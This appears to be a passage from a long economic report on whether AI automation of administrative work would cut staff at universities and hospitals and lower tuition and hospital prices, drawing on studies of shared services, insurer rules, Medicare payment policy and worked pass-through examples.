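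Another explanation is that students want more help, and helping them keeps them enrolled. Donna Desrochers, a higher education consultant, told Povich that staff now do counseling and advising that professors used to do. Kelchen cites research in which spending on student services improved graduation rates. If so, AI would mostly lead to more service, because students who get quick answers will ask more questions. But this explanation doesn't fit recent figures well, because administrative spending per student at public universities rose 6.3% between 2016 and 2021, while spending on student services fell.

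Universities also compete for students, donors and prestige. Michael Delucchi, a sociologist who studied university bureaucracies, told Povich the attitude was "if Yale did something and hired someone, then we need to." A university with this attitude would spend what AI saves on matching its rivals, so staff numbers might stay level even if each office became much more efficient.

Benjamin Ginsberg, a political scientist, argues in *The Fall of the Faculty* (2011) that administrators hire subordinates to raise their own standing and then invent work to keep them busy. Richard Vedder, an economist at a libertarian think tank, adds that officials hire people they can blame when something goes wrong. If they are right, AI will eliminate clerks' jobs before managers' jobs, and managers will give new projects to clerks whose work disappears.

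Kelchen's data offer some support for the idea that administration grows more easily when nobody has to pay for it directly. At some universities, each school keeps much of the money it earns and pays the central offices for their services. After adjusting for other differences, Kelchen found that these universities spent a smaller share of their payroll on general administration and computing than universities with traditional budgets. But the budget rules may not be the cause, because a university that is short of money might change them and cut administration at the same time.

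The schools in his data also cut departmental support staff much more often than executives. A school with one dean and two associate deans has few executives to lose, so their number will rarely change, and the difference doesn't necessarily mean that managers were protecting themselves.

Finally, professors may have handed work over to other staff. In the 1990s, William Massy and Robert Zemsky described how faculty gradually moved their effort from teaching and committee work to research, while other employees took over the work they dropped. AI could strengthen or reverse this shift. Professors might hand over still more work because it costs so little, or they might use an AI agent to do their own expense claims and no longer need the department's bookkeeper.

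These explanations overlap, and the evidence doesn't favor any one of them. Only the regulation explanation clearly predicts a smaller staff. The others suggest that universities will keep most of their people unless money runs short, which fits how universities have behaved in the past. When a school's total payroll fell, the number of non-faculty employees fell in 87% of cases, compared with 75% for tenured and tenure-track faculty, according to Kelchen. When payroll held steady or rose, non-faculty numbers fell in 31% of cases and tenured or tenure-track numbers in 46%.

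### What have universities done with AI so far?

Little data exists on how much AI has saved in university administration, and most published figures come from companies that sell the software. One of the more detailed accounts is Campus Technology's *From Calls to Clicks* (2026), a promotional paper about the University of Houston. The university's virtual assistant handled more than 9,000 conversations in its first semester and resolved 82% of them, and calls about financial aid fell by 28%.

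If each of the roughly 7,400 resolved conversations replaced a ten-minute call, the assistant saved about 1,200 hours, or nearly two full-time jobs for a semester. The ten-minute figure is a guess, and some students would not have called at all. The paper describes the benefit as staff time for more personal support, not as a smaller payroll.

St. Petersburg College in Florida uses several AI agents to answer students' questions when its offices are normally closed. Campus Technology's *Beyond the Chatbot* (2026), also a promotional paper, emphasizes that the college needed no new budget or extra computing staff. So the agents mainly improve service, at little extra cost.

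The University of California, San Diego, runs openly available AI models on its own computers and lets people on campus build tools with them (Campus Technology, *Supporting Citizen Developers and AI Innovation at UC San Diego*, 2026). A department could automate a form without waiting for central programmers, although somebody has to maintain the models and check the tools. At the University of Arizona, faculty and staff are drawing up a plan for AI on campus. The university's chief AI officer wants the technology to help workers rather than replace them (Sannappanavar, *U of A's AI chief*, 2026).

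However, universities are cutting a lot of jobs, and the number of employees who don't teach is starting to fall after decades of growth (Marcus 2026, *Colleges are cutting administrative jobs*). The University of Utah could cut up to 855 positions by next summer (Moody 2026, *Some Campuses Announced Massive Personnel Cuts in September*) as it prepares for lower enrollment (Unglesbee 2026, *University of Utah could cut up to 15% of staff*). The University of Oregon plans to cut more than 100 jobs because of a $65 million deficit (Moody 2026, *Personnel Cuts Impact Both Public and Private Campuses*). UCLA, which projected a $220 million deficit for 2025–26, is consolidating senior administrative roles (Daily Bruin 2026).

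A deficit and AI can both contribute to the same staff cut. A university that has to save $5 million may cut accountants because software can take over some of their work, but mention only the deficit when it announces the cuts. Results from a survey by CUPA-HR, the association for college personnel staff, seem at first to fit this explanation. Colleges cut staff deeply last year while adding tenure-track professors at the fastest rate since at least 2016 (Unglesbee, 2026, *Colleges made deep staff cuts while adding tenure-track faculty last year*).

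But universities made similar choices before they had AI agents. In Kelchen's records for 2015 to 2024, universities that cut their total spending reduced pay for finance and for general administration more than 60% of the time, but cut pay for research administration only half the time. So lower spending on finance offices in 2026 is weak evidence of AI's effect.

A better test would compare universities that had automated their offices with others that had similar deficits but hadn't. Universities have tended to rehire staff when their budgets recovered, so it would also help to see whether they do so again, since they won't need to if AI is doing the work.

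### How much did merged offices save?

Universities have tried to shrink their administration before by setting up shared service centers. In these centers, one pool of specialists handles tasks such as travel claims and payroll for many departments, instead of each department employing its own generalist. Like AI, the centers were supposed to let fewer people handle the same paperwork. The savings have mostly been smaller or slower than planned.

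The University of Michigan and its consultant, Accenture, predicted savings of up to $17 million a year. By late 2013 the forecast had fallen to $2 million to $3 million for the first year and $5 million to $6 million a year after that, according to Inside Higher Ed. These forecasts did not include $1 million a year in rent, $4 million to fit out the building and an $11.7 million contract with Accenture. At $5.5 million a year, the savings would take about three and a half years to cover these costs, though Accenture's contract also included other projects.

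Ten years later, the center had grown from about 20 employees to about 320 while its budget stayed near $13 million, according to the University of Michigan Faculty Senate's *Financial Affairs Advisory Committee (FAAC) Minutes of Meeting* (2024). Twenty people can't have cost $13 million, so the two budgets probably don't cover the same things. The center's head told the committee that nobody had lost a job. She credited the savings to automation, which she said had let the center take on more work without hiring. Professors at the meeting complained of slow responses and of having to justify their expenses, which suggests that some of the work had moved back to them.

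The closest precedent for AI is probably a University of California project called UCPath, because it combined new software with a merged office and a precise plan for cutting staff. The university was running 11 versions of an old payroll and personnel system. In 2011 it planned to replace them with a single system and cut the staff doing this work by 55%, from 2,743 to 1,224. It expected to save a total of $753 million, mostly from these job cuts, against costs of $306 million.

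By 2017 the university expected none of the $753 million, and the cost had risen to at least $942 million, according to the California State Auditor's *Increasing Costs and Scheduling Delays Have Hampered the UCPath Project* (2017). The old system was more than 30 years old and at risk of failing, so the university would have had to spend some of that money anyway. The staff cuts failed because the campuses didn't plan to make them. Riverside intended to use any time the software saved to cope with growth, and Berkeley and Irvine had no immediate plans to cut staff.

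Smaller projects did better. The College of Liberal Arts at the University of Texas at Austin was saving about $500,000 a year, or 4% of its $12 million staff budget. It gave employees time to decide whether to join the center or find another job. Berkeley laid off 120 people, about 1% of its staff, in an earlier reorganization, according to the Stony Brook University Senate's *Report on Shared Services* (2012). The report, which covers seven universities, found a general belief that sharing services saved money but "limited precise data." Several of the universities warned against merging offices and automating them at the same time.

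Estimates from Britain are also modest. Times Higher Education's *Universities would share 'almost all' services to help finances* (2025) reports that the consultancy EY put the saving from shared services at 6% to 10% of costs. If American universities saved 10% on finance, personnel, general administration and research administration, their payrolls would fall by about 1%.

The most rigorous study, by Elston and Dixon, found that sharing services such as accounting and procurement had no significant effect on how efficiently English local councils ran their administration. Merging professional work, as opposed to automated clerical work, slightly raised the administrative share, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Austerity in English local government*. Universities differ from councils, but both employ lawyers and accountants whose work doesn't get much cheaper at a larger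 scale.

That finding is less discouraging for AI than for mergers, because software that checks invoices shortens an accountant's work, whereas moving her to another building doesn't. But *The invisible majority*, a 2026 report on British universities by Verhamme and Britton, found that universities that skimp on training and on redesigning their procedures still need the administrative jobs they expected new systems to reduce. A software company sponsored the report, which is based partly on surveys of about 450 people, mostly university staff with a stake in the answer.

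A university can shrink an office that AI has made more efficient without laying anyone off. If one in eight employees leaves each year and the university replaces none of them, a finance office of 300 falls to about 150 in five years. This would work only if the software took over the departing employees' work and managers resisted using the vacant posts for other work.

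## Would lower administrative costs reach patients and students as lower prices?

Patients and students would probably get only part of any administrative savings, and often only after several years. A hospital that needs fewer clerks will charge less only if rivals undercut it, insurers bargain its prices down or the government pays it less. Colleges face less of this pressure, because many set prices based on what families and states will pay.

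### Competition and monopoly

Pass-through is the fraction of a cost saving that reaches buyers as a lower price. It depends mostly on how much competition sellers face and on whether they all make the same saving.

Suppose ten clinics in a city offer the same scan for $105, and each scan costs them $100 to provide. Software then cuts every clinic's paperwork costs by $10 a scan. One clinic drops its price to $100 to attract patients, and the others have to match it. They keep undercutting each other until the price reaches $95, where each clinic earns $5 a scan, as it did before. Patients get the whole $10. If only one clinic had the software, it could charge just under $105 and keep nearly all the saving.

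Now suppose a town has only one clinic. At $200 a scan, it gets 100 patients a month, and each $1 cut in the price brings in one more. When each scan costs the clinic $100, its most profitable price is $200. The table shows the clinic's choices once the cost falls to $90.

| Price | Scans a month | Monthly profit |
|---|---|---|
| $200 (keeps the whole saving) | 100 | $11,000 |
| $195 (passes on half) | 105 | $11,025 |
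| $190 (passes on all of it) | 110 | $11,000 |

The clinic's most profitable price is now $195, which would give patients half of the saving. Their share is half because we assume that each dollar off the price brings in the same number of additional patients. But the clinic gains only $25 a month by cutting its price, so it may leave the price unchanged.

The effect on prices also depends on the kind of cost saved. If the software instead saved the clinic's head office $1,000 a month regardless of the number of scans, $200 would still be the most profitable price, because an extra scan would still cost $100. Billing costs rise with the number of patients, but the costs of legal and executive offices mostly don't. Savings in those offices are therefore less likely to lower prices, at least until lower overheads attract new competitors.

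### How hospitals and insurers would split a saving

Few hospital patients shop by price. Only about 2% of hospitals' revenue comes directly from patients, according to Paragon Health Institute's *The Hospital Cost Crisis*, so prices depend mainly on bargaining between hospitals and insurers.

Suppose an operation costs a hospital $10,000, and the insurer could send the patient to a rival for $14,000. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, they might settle halfway, at $12,000. When automation cuts the hospital's cost to $9,000, the halfway point falls to $11,500, and the insurer gets half of the saving. If the rival also lowers its price by $1,000, the halfway point falls to $11,000, and the insurer gets all of it.

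Many insurers can't bargain effectively with a hospital because they have no good alternative to it. In nearly half of American metropolitan areas, one or two health systems provided all inpatient hospital care in 2022, according to a KFF analysis. *The Price Ain't Right?* (Cooper, Craig and colleagues, 2019) used claims from three large private insurers and found that hospitals with no local competitors charged 12% more than hospitals with at least four competitors. Hospitals have also been buying doctors' practices. The share of doctors they employ rose from 26% in 2012 to more than 55% in 2024, according to Paragon.

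Cutler and Klarnet found that when hip and knee replacements became outpatient operations, providers and payers shared the savings. Insurers could get a share because outpatient surgery has its own, lower rate. But an operation has the same code and price whether software or clerks bill for it, so an insurer would have to notice the saving and ask for a discount.

Paragon, which favors less regulation, blames the long rise in hospital prices on government rules that protect hospitals from competition. It reports that hospitals' operating profit averaged 6.4% in 2024. That is comfortable, but it means hospitals spent most of the extra revenue from higher prices. Nearly two-thirds of general hospitals are tax-exempt and have no shareholders to pay, so they could easily spend administrative savings on buildings, equipment or wages instead of lowering prices.

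Pearson argues that insurers will have to demand lower rates when AI makes care cheaper to deliver. She adds that most employers, who pay much of the bill, can't tell whether a hospital's software saves them money or only improves the hospital's margin.

Hospitals also won't all save at the same time. Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* reports the bank UBS's view that large for-profit chains such as HCA can invest in AI faster than non-profit hospitals, and that their advantage may last for a while. During that time they would be like the one clinic with the software.

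### Medicare's rates and Maryland's budgets

Medicare takes back some savings automatically, because its yearly increases already assume that hospitals become more productive. Suppose the prices hospitals pay rise 3% and productivity across the economy rises 1%. Medicare then raises its rates by only 2%, which saves taxpayers 1% no matter how much any one hospital saves. A hospital that automates enough to save 1% of its costs keeps the same margin, one that saves 3% keeps the other two points, and one that saves nothing has costs that rise faster than its payments.

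Since 2014, a Maryland state commission has set each hospital's revenue for the year in advance, across all insurers. A hospital that cuts its billing costs during the year keeps the savings, because its revenue doesn't change. Insurers and patients benefit only if the commission sets the hospital's revenue lower the next year.

In *Did Maryland's All-Payer Global Budget Revenue Model Change Hospital Margins*, Adegoke (2026) compared Maryland's hospitals with those in Massachusetts from 2010 to 2023. Profit margins in Maryland were about two percentage points higher than the comparison predicted, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Revenue per inpatient stay rose by a third more than in Massachusetts, but the gap shrank to about 3% in an analysis of 2010 to 2019 that adjusted for differences in patients and insurance.

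There is no clear sign that Maryland's hospitals turned savings into profit. They may have spent the money or saved very little. An earlier evaluation that Adegoke cites found that payments from Medicare and private insurers grew more slowly in Maryland than in comparison areas, mostly for outpatient care. A commission that can lower every insurer's payments at once could pass on administrative savings that way, but nobody has yet tested whether Maryland's would.

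### Insurers and the 80/85 rule

Since 2011 federal law has required health insurers to spend at least 80% of premiums on medical claims and improving the quality of care in plans for individuals and small employers, and at least 85% in plans for large employers. The rest covers administration, marketing and profit. Insurers whose three-year average falls below the minimum must refund the difference. *2026 Medical Loss Ratio Rebates* (McGough, Ortaliza and Cox, 2026) puts the refunds due in 2026 at about $759 million.

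The rule doesn't force insurers to pass on their administrative savings. Suppose an insurer collects $1,000 in premiums and spends $800 on claims and $150 on administration, leaving $50 of profit. If AI halves its administrative costs, its profit rises to $125. It still spends 80% of premiums on claims, so the rule doesn't require it to return any of the savings to customers.

Savings on medical care work differently. If the same insurer spends $10 on software that catches $40 of inflated hospital bills, its claims fall to $760 and it must refund the $40, so it pays for the software but keeps none of the savings. It could lower the premium to $950 instead, but then the most it can keep for administration and profit falls from $200 to $190.

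In the example, administrative discipline does matter to the insurer, because cutting administrative costs is one of the few ways left to raise profit. FREOPP, a free-market think tank, argues instead that insurers learn from the rule "that administrative discipline does not matter." Its argument is stronger for administrative work that keeps medical costs down, such as auditing claims.

The best study of the rule, *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018), supports this distinction. It used insurers' financial reports from 2005 to 2013 to compare companies that had been below the minimum with companies that already met it. Among those below it, claims rose 7% in the individual market and about 2% in the group market, although the group estimate is imprecise. Premiums did not fall. The researchers also found signs of small cuts in administrative spending.

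Patients may still have benefited from the higher claims. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the increase probably came from lower out-of-pocket costs. The study also can't exclude the possibility that the rule changed the behavior of all insurers, including those in the comparison group.

Most insurers now spend well above the minimum on care, so the rule has little effect on many of them. In 2025 claims took 93% of premiums in the individual market, 87% in the small-group market and 91% in the large-group market. The small share left over also limits how much customers could gain from lower administrative costs. Large-group insurers kept 9% of premiums for administration, taxes and profit, so halving all three would lower premiums by 4.5%.

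About two-thirds of people with insurance through work are in plans that the rule doesn't cover. Their employers pay the claims themselves and hire an insurer to process them for a fee. Workers would benefit from automation if the fee fell and the employer used the savings for wages or lower premiums.

### Will insurers compete their savings away?

According to Axios, UBS expects AI to make the whole insurance industry more efficient and the gains from lower administrative costs to be "competed away over time." Insurers are all buying similar tools, so, as in the ten-clinic example, none gets a lasting advantage. UBS also expects insurers to reinvest the gains in other ways, which could mean better benefits or more software as well as lower premiums.

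Evidence from Medicare Advantage suggests that competition would lead insurers to pass on only part of their savings. Cabral, Geruso and Mahoney (2018), in *Do Larger Health Insurance Subsidies Benefit Patients or Producers?*, studied a change in the law that raised the government's payments to some of these plans. An extra dollar from the government affects an insurer's finances much as a dollar of saved costs does. Insurers passed on 45 cents of each extra dollar in lower premiums and another 9 cents in better benefits. The premium reduction ranged from 13 cents in the least competitive markets to 74 cents in the most competitive.

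Insurers also can't pass on savings they haven't made. Beaver, Chukwueke and colleagues report in *How insurers can turn tech spend into a reinvestment engine* that health insurers' administrative costs rose from $72 billion in 2014 to $131 billion in 2024 despite heavy spending on technology. Premiums also grew over those years, so insurers may not have become less efficient, but they had no drop in administrative costs to pass on to customers.

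Even real savings may be hard to notice while overall medical costs are rising. The consultancy PwC expects employers' medical costs to rise 9% next year, Axios reports. If administrative savings reduced that increase by one percentage point, employers would still pay 8% more.

### Medicare's efficiency adjustment

In January 2026 Medicare began cutting many doctors' fees on the assumption that their work had become more efficient. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, calls this the efficiency adjustment.

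Medicare gives each service a number of points, called relative value units, for the doctor's work, the practice's expenses and malpractice insurance. It multiplies the total by a dollar amount called the conversion factor. The adjustment takes 2.5% off the work points for most services, and CMS plans to make a new adjustment every three years. CMS calculated the 2.5% by adding up five years of economy-wide productivity figures.

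According to the American Medical Association's *2026 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Final Rule* (2025), the cut applies to 91% of physician services. CMS exempted services it pays for by time, such as office visits, along with maternity care, telehealth and new billing codes. Most specialties lose about 1% of their Medicare payments, because the cut reduces only the part of each fee that covers the physician's work.

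An operation might have 10 work points and 8 points for everything else. Medicare's conversion factor for most doctors was $32.35 in 2025 and is $33.40 in 2026.

| | Points | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 | $582 |
| 2026 without the adjustment | 18 | $601 |
| 2026 with the adjustment | 17.75 | $593 |

The adjustment takes $8 off, but the surgeon still earns $11 more than the year before. Most of the rise comes from a one-year increase of 2.5% that Congress approved. According to KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026), fees will fall by an average of 2.31% in 2027, mainly because that increase expires. This drop in Medicare's dollar prices will have little to do with productivity.

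The efficiency adjustment doesn't lower Medicare's total bill either. When CMS changes the points, the law requires it to keep total spending on doctors roughly the same. CMS therefore raised the conversion factor by 0.49% to offset this cut and some other corrections. In effect, the adjustment moves money from surgeons and radiologists to family doctors and psychiatrists.

Doctors have criticized the reasoning behind CMS's efficiency adjustment. In a letter quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians criticize CMS’ efficiency adjustment*, 34 medical organizations said that experienced doctors may work faster but also take the hardest cases. The American College of Surgeons' *Evidence Fails to Support Proposed CMS “Efficiency Adjustment” Payment Rule* (2025) describes a study of more than 1.7 million operations, which found that operations have become longer and more complex since 2019.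 They now take about 3% longer, according to the University of Washington's *Surgeries getting longer as cases grow more complex*.

Some evidence also supports CMS. *Surgical Procedure Time Comparisons* (Reid, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies from the past two decades that found many of Medicare's surgery times were longer than actual operating times. Both findings can be true. If Medicare pays for 120 minutes and an operation used to take 90, it still overpays when the operation takes 93.

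### Could fees follow administrative costs?

The efficiency adjustment applies to doctors' own work, while billing staff and software count as practice expenses. Medicare ties each specialty's total for those expenses to survey data from 2007 or earlier, so a practice that automated its billing this year would not affect those data. CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026) proposes phasing out this link to the old surveys.

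CMS wants to replace the surveys with cost data that it can update and audit. Fees would then fall for any specialty whose office costs fell faster than others'. But if AI cut every practice's costs by the same percentage, the law on total spending would return the savings to practices through a higher conversion factor. In that case, spending would fall only if Congress lowered the yearly update.

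In a way, Congress has already done so. Medicare's permanent payment update is 0.25% a year for most doctors, while CMS projected that the cost of running a practice would rise 2.7% in 2026. At that rate, a practice has to find savings of about 2.4% a year to maintain its margin on Medicare patients. MedPAC, Congress's adviser on Medicare, worries that the growing gap between payments and costs will lead doctors to see fewer Medicare patients or sell their practices to hospitals, which could raise spending. It recommends tying the update to practice costs.

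Changes in Medicare's points could also affect prices for private patients. Cicala and colleagues note that private insurers often use Medicare's fee schedule to avoid negotiating a price for every code.

The Peterson Health Technology Institute wants payers to set new rates for care that software delivers. Its director, Pearson, told Shryock (2026) in *Why fee-for-service could push AI's health care costs up, not down* that most fees reflect the time and effort a clinician is expected to put in. Software needs very little of either, so a company could bill for a service many times at a rate meant for human work.

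CMS made a small move in this direction in July, when it proposed updating the rates for remote monitoring because the devices may cost less than it had assumed. Pearson also favors paying for results. A new Medicare program called ACCESS pays technology companies that manage chronic illness if patients reach set health goals.

Paying for results doesn't automatically pass on administrative savings. Accountable care organizations are groups of doctors and hospitals that earn a bonus when their patients cost Medicare less than a target. They saved Medicare about $2.5 billion in 2024 compared with those targets, according to CMS. But the targets are based on what Medicare pays, so a group that halves its own paperwork costs keeps the savings.

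### Bowen's argument about colleges

In *The Costs of Higher Education* (1980), the economist and former university president Howard Bowen argued that a college's revenue determines its costs. In his view, colleges want excellence and prestige and can always find another worthwhile thing to buy, so each one raises all the money it can and spends all that it raises. If he was right, a university that saves $10 million on its finance office will hire more professors or renovate a laboratory instead of lowering tuition.

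Some evidence fits Bowen's theory. Last year American colleges cut staff deeply while adding tenure-track professors, roughly as he would have predicted. *Credit Supply and the Rise in College Tuition* (Lucca, Nadauld and Shen, 2019) found that tuition rose by about 60 cents for each extra dollar the federal government let students borrow in subsidized loans, evidently because students could pay more.

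Archibald and Feldman (2008), in *Explaining Increases in Higher Education Costs*, found more support for Baumol's cost disease than for the theory that costs rise mainly because colleges spend whatever they raise. They compared colleges with other industries and found that costs had followed a similar path in other services that depend on highly educated workers, including for-profit services. If colleges' spending habits were the main cause, college costs should have followed a different path.

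Bowen's argument is also hard to refute because it fits falling budgets as well as rising ones. When the University of Oregon cuts jobs after losing revenue, its spending is still following its revenue. The argument doesn't explain how much revenue a college can raise, which depends on families, legislatures and rival colleges.

### How do colleges set tuition?

At public universities, boards or legislatures usually set tuition, and they have to consider voters as well as costs. *State Divestment and Tuition at Public Institutions* (Webber, 2017) estimated that for every $1,000 per student that states cut from university funding, students paid about $257 more in tuition and fees. Universities covered the rest in other ways, such as spending less.

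An administrative saving of $1,000 per student helps a university's budget about as much as $1,000 of extra state money. If universities lowered tuition after a budget gain by as much as they raise it after an equal loss, students would get roughly a quarter of the saving. Their share may be smaller, because universities may raise tuition more readily than they lower it, and the legislature may take back part of the saving.

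Private colleges publish a high price and then discount it, by more than half for the average first-year student. The discount depends partly on the student's grades and what the family can afford. Suppose a college publishes tuition of $46,000 and offers a family a $26,000 grant because it thinks they will pay $20,000. If software cuts the college's costs by $1,000 a student, the family is still willing to pay $20,000. The college has a reason to offer a larger grant only if the family might choose another college.

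### Fewer students and cheaper competitors

More families will be able to bargain with colleges in the coming years. The Western Interstate Commission for Higher Education projects that the annual number of high school graduates will fall by 13% between 2025 and 2041. Colleges that struggle to fill their classes will have to offer larger grants or spend more on attracting students, but those that turn away most applicants will face much less pressure.

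Falling enrollment also offsets savings. Suppose a college with 10,000 students spends $50 million on administration, or $5,000 each. If it loses a tenth of its students and AI cuts its administrative costs by a tenth, it spends $45 million on 9,000 students, which is still $5,000 each. The saving keeps tuition from rising but gives the college no room to lower it.

Competitors that offer students a different, cheaper product can do more to lower prices. *Can Online Delivery Increase Access to Education?* (Goodman, Melkers and Pallais, 2019) reports that Georgia Tech's online master's degree in computer science cost about $7,000, compared with about $45,000 for out-of-state students on campus. The online degree is cheaper mostly because the university can teach many more students online than would fit in its classrooms and chose to charge them less, not because of savings on paperwork.

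## How far could prices fall within a few years?

Automating paperwork could plausibly lower hospital prices by about 4%, and what a public university spends on each student by about 1%. Each reduction would happen once, over several years in which other costs would go on rising. The estimates come from multiplying four fractions:

price fall = administrative share × fraction of that work AI can do × net saving on that work × pass-through

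The net saving is the part of the old cost that the organization no longer has to pay, minus what it spends on the AI and on people to check its output. The formula assumes that the price roughly covers the cost and that the amount of paperwork stays the same.

### A hospital and a university

If administration makes up 25% of a $10,000 hospital bill, it costs $2,500. If AI can do 60% of it, that is work that now costs $1,500. Assuming the software and the people who check its output cost half as much, the hospital saves $750. If half of that saving reaches the payer, the bill falls by $375, or 3.75%.

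The 25% is close to Himmelstein and colleagues' broad average for hospitals. The 60% is generous. *Innovaccer-CHIME 2030 Survey Reveals AI Will Automate Nearly Two-Thirds of Administrative Work* (Pennic, 2026) reports a survey of 73 health-system leaders in which the front-runners would automate about 62% of administrative tasks by 2030. But Innovaccer sells software to health systems, and a typical hospital will be slower than the front-runners. In the survey, the front-runners would also do three times the work with the same staff, so their payroll wouldn't shrink. They would save money only if they would otherwise have hired people for the extra work.

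There is little evidence on the net saving. After adopting AI, the University of Wisconsin's health system spent $4.4 million less on human scribes and cut its budget by $2 million, so its net saving was 45% of what it saved on scribes. But those scribes had one task, which the software took over, and most clerks have several. The 50% pass-through is about the share of extra government payments that Medicare Advantage insurers passed on to their members. Hospitals with few rivals may pass on less.

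Under these assumptions together, a hospital's administrative costs would fall by 30% and its total costs by 7.5%. McKinsey and Harvard researchers forecast a 9% to 19% cut in administrative costs. HCA, the large hospital chain, expects AI to save it about 0.6% of revenue this year.

In EAB's model budget, administrative and support labor is about 13% of university spending. Webber's estimates of how tuition responds to state funding suggest that students would get about a quarter of any savings. With the same 60% and 50% as before, prices would fall by 13% × 60% × 50% × 25%, or just under 1%. With the hospital's 50% pass-through, they would fall by 1.95%.

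Students might notice more than that, because tuition covers only part of a public university's spending. At public four-year colleges, administrative labor costs about $7,200 per student. AI would do work that costs $4,320, the college would save $2,160, and $540 of that would reach the student. That is about 4% of published in-state tuition, but less than 2% of a student's full budget for the year, including housing and food.

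### High and low cases

| | Administrative share | Work AI does | Net saving | Pass-through | Price fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, low | 18% | 30% | 25% | 15% | 0.2% |
| Hospital, middle | 25% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 3.75% |
| Hospital, high | 27% | 80% | 75% | 75% | 12% |
| University, low | 5.5% | 30% | 25% | 15% | 0.06% |
| University, middle | 13% | 60% | 50% | 25% | 1.0% |
| University, high | 16% | 80% | 75% | 50% | 4.8% |

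The low administrative shares include only a hospital's administrative cost center and a university's most clearly administrative work, such as finance and personnel. The 75% net saving comes from the investors' claim, which Pennic reported, that billing agents return four times their cost. A program that costs $1 and saves $4 leaves $3, or 75% of the saving. The pass-through rates of 15% and 75% are close to what Medicare Advantage insurers passed on in premiums in the least and most competitive markets.

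The low figures for AI's work and net saving reflect hospitals' trouble in getting past trials. Aashima Gupta of Google Cloud warned that unpredictable costs and growing technical complexity could stop health care organizations from expanding their use of AI (reported in Hughes 2026, *Healthcare struggles to scale AI past pilot stage*). A Deloitte study found that many health systems can't yet say what the software earns them (described in Condon 2026, *CFOs struggle to prove AI's value*). The net saving can even be negative. In Pearson's example, a tool saves $10 million but costs $12 million, which would raise prices if the hospital passed on the extra cost.

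The extreme rows require all four fractions to be low or all four to be high. Competition makes that a little more likely than if the fractions were independent, because a hospital with strong rivals has more reason both to look for savings and to pass them on. But tasks get harder to automate as a hospital automates more of its work, so a high fraction of work done by AI probably goes with a lower net saving.

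### What would a 20% fall take?

Administration accounts for 25% of hospital prices. Using AI to cut administrative costs could therefore lower prices by at most 25%, and only if AI did all the administrative work for free and hospitals passed on all the savings.

If administration is 25% of spending, a 20% fall in prices would need the other three fractions to multiply to 80%. For example, AI would have to do about 93% of the administrative work at a net saving of 93%, and payers would have to receive 93% of the benefit. With the fractions in the high hospital case, administration would have to make up 44% of spending. If administration is 18% of a hospital's spending, cutting administrative costs can't lower its prices by 20%.

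The maximum saving is larger if administration includes the notes and forms that doctors and nurses write, which hospitals record as clinical spending. But AI scribes, which take over some of that work, have so far increased the number of visits by less than 2%.

A public university that gave students the whole saving could cut tuition by a larger percentage than its administrative share of costs, because the state and others pay much of the cost of a degree. The total cost of the degree still could not fall by more than that share.

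### A lower price or slower growth?

Hospital prices rose 3.3% in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AHA* (2026). A one-time cut of 3.75% would offset about 14 months of price growth at that rate. For an operation that costs $10,000, the table compares this cut with annual price growth that is permanently half a percentage point lower.

| | Prices rise 3.3% a year | 3.75% cut now, then 3.3% a year | No cut, 2.8% a year |
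|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $10,000 | $9,625 | $10,000 |
| After 5 years | $11,800 | $11,300 | $11,500 |
| After 10 years | $13,800 | $13,300 | $13,200 |
| After 20 years | $19,100 | $18,400 | $17,400 |

The one-time cut lowers what patients and insurers pay in every later year. But after about eight years, the small slowdown in price growth saves them more, and the difference keeps growing.

Savings could continue for a while if AI took over more of the work each year. If hospitals cut administrative costs by 10% every year and passed on half the savings, the first year's cut would take 1.25% off prices. The fifth year's cut would take off only about 0.8%, because less administration would be left. To stop prices rising in dollars through these savings alone, hospitals would have to cut administrative costs by about 26% in the first year and about a third in the second.

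Hospitals say they have no room to lower prices. The American Hospital Association's *5 Things to Know about the Costs of Caring Report 2026* (2026) points out that hospital expenses rose 7.5% in 2025, more than twice as fast as prices. This comparison is misleading because expenses also rise when hospitals treat more people. Inpatient volume rose 5.3% that year and outpatient volume 9.8%, so the average cost per treatment rose or fell by at most about 2%. Even so, hospitals' profit margins seem to have slipped slightly, which would make them more eager to keep any savings from AI.

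There is also little sign yet of cheaper AI-assisted services elsewhere in the economy. In April 2026, David Kelly of JPMorgan Asset Management thought it unlikely that most companies had saved much with the newest models, and even less likely that they had passed savings on, according to Axios' *The messy interplay between AI, productivity and inflation*. Hospitals and universities buy electricity, construction work and memory chips, and Kelly added that AI was pushing up the prices of all three.

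### Health care's productivity record

Slower price growth over many years would require productivity to rise every year, and health care has a poor record of achieving that. American health care productivity has stalled for 25 years, according to *Healthcare productivity has stalled for 25 years. Can AI fix it?* (Diaz, 2026). McKinsey's figures show it falling by about 1% a year between 2019 and 2025.

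In the middle hospital case, the same care would cost 7.5% less. Spread over five years, that is a productivity gain of about 1.6% a year, which would turn an annual decline of 1% into a rise of about 0.6%. Productivity in the private economy grew 2% a year over the same period, so health care would still fall behind, and the extra growth would end after the fifth year.

Andy Cates's *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (Haver Analytics, 2025) adds that since the end of 2023, employment in health and social care in the United States, Britain and Japan has grown three to four times as fast as total employment. It also warns that productivity in health care is hard to measure. If a surgeon does the same number of operations with fewer complications, care has improved, but the statistics may show no change. Productivity has probably improved more than the official figures show, as the spread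 of same-day knee replacements suggests.

Encoura, a higher education research company, found that years of investment in software for admissions, student records and finance also barely changed the share of public four-year colleges' spending that goes to wages and benefits. The companies selling the software had promised it would save labor. It may have saved some, because the share could stay about the same if colleges spent the savings on other employees.

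### Did administration cause the long price rise?

Administration's share of spending has changed much less than spending itself. *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?*, a short book by the economists Helland and Tabarrok (2019), reports that health spending per person rose from $1,185 in 1960 to $10,363 in 2016, adjusted for inflation. The book uses a simple calculation to show that administration can't account for most of the increase. If spending started at $1,000, with $100 of it administrative, and everything else doubled, administration would have to grow to $8,200, or 82% of all health spending, for the total to reach $10,000.

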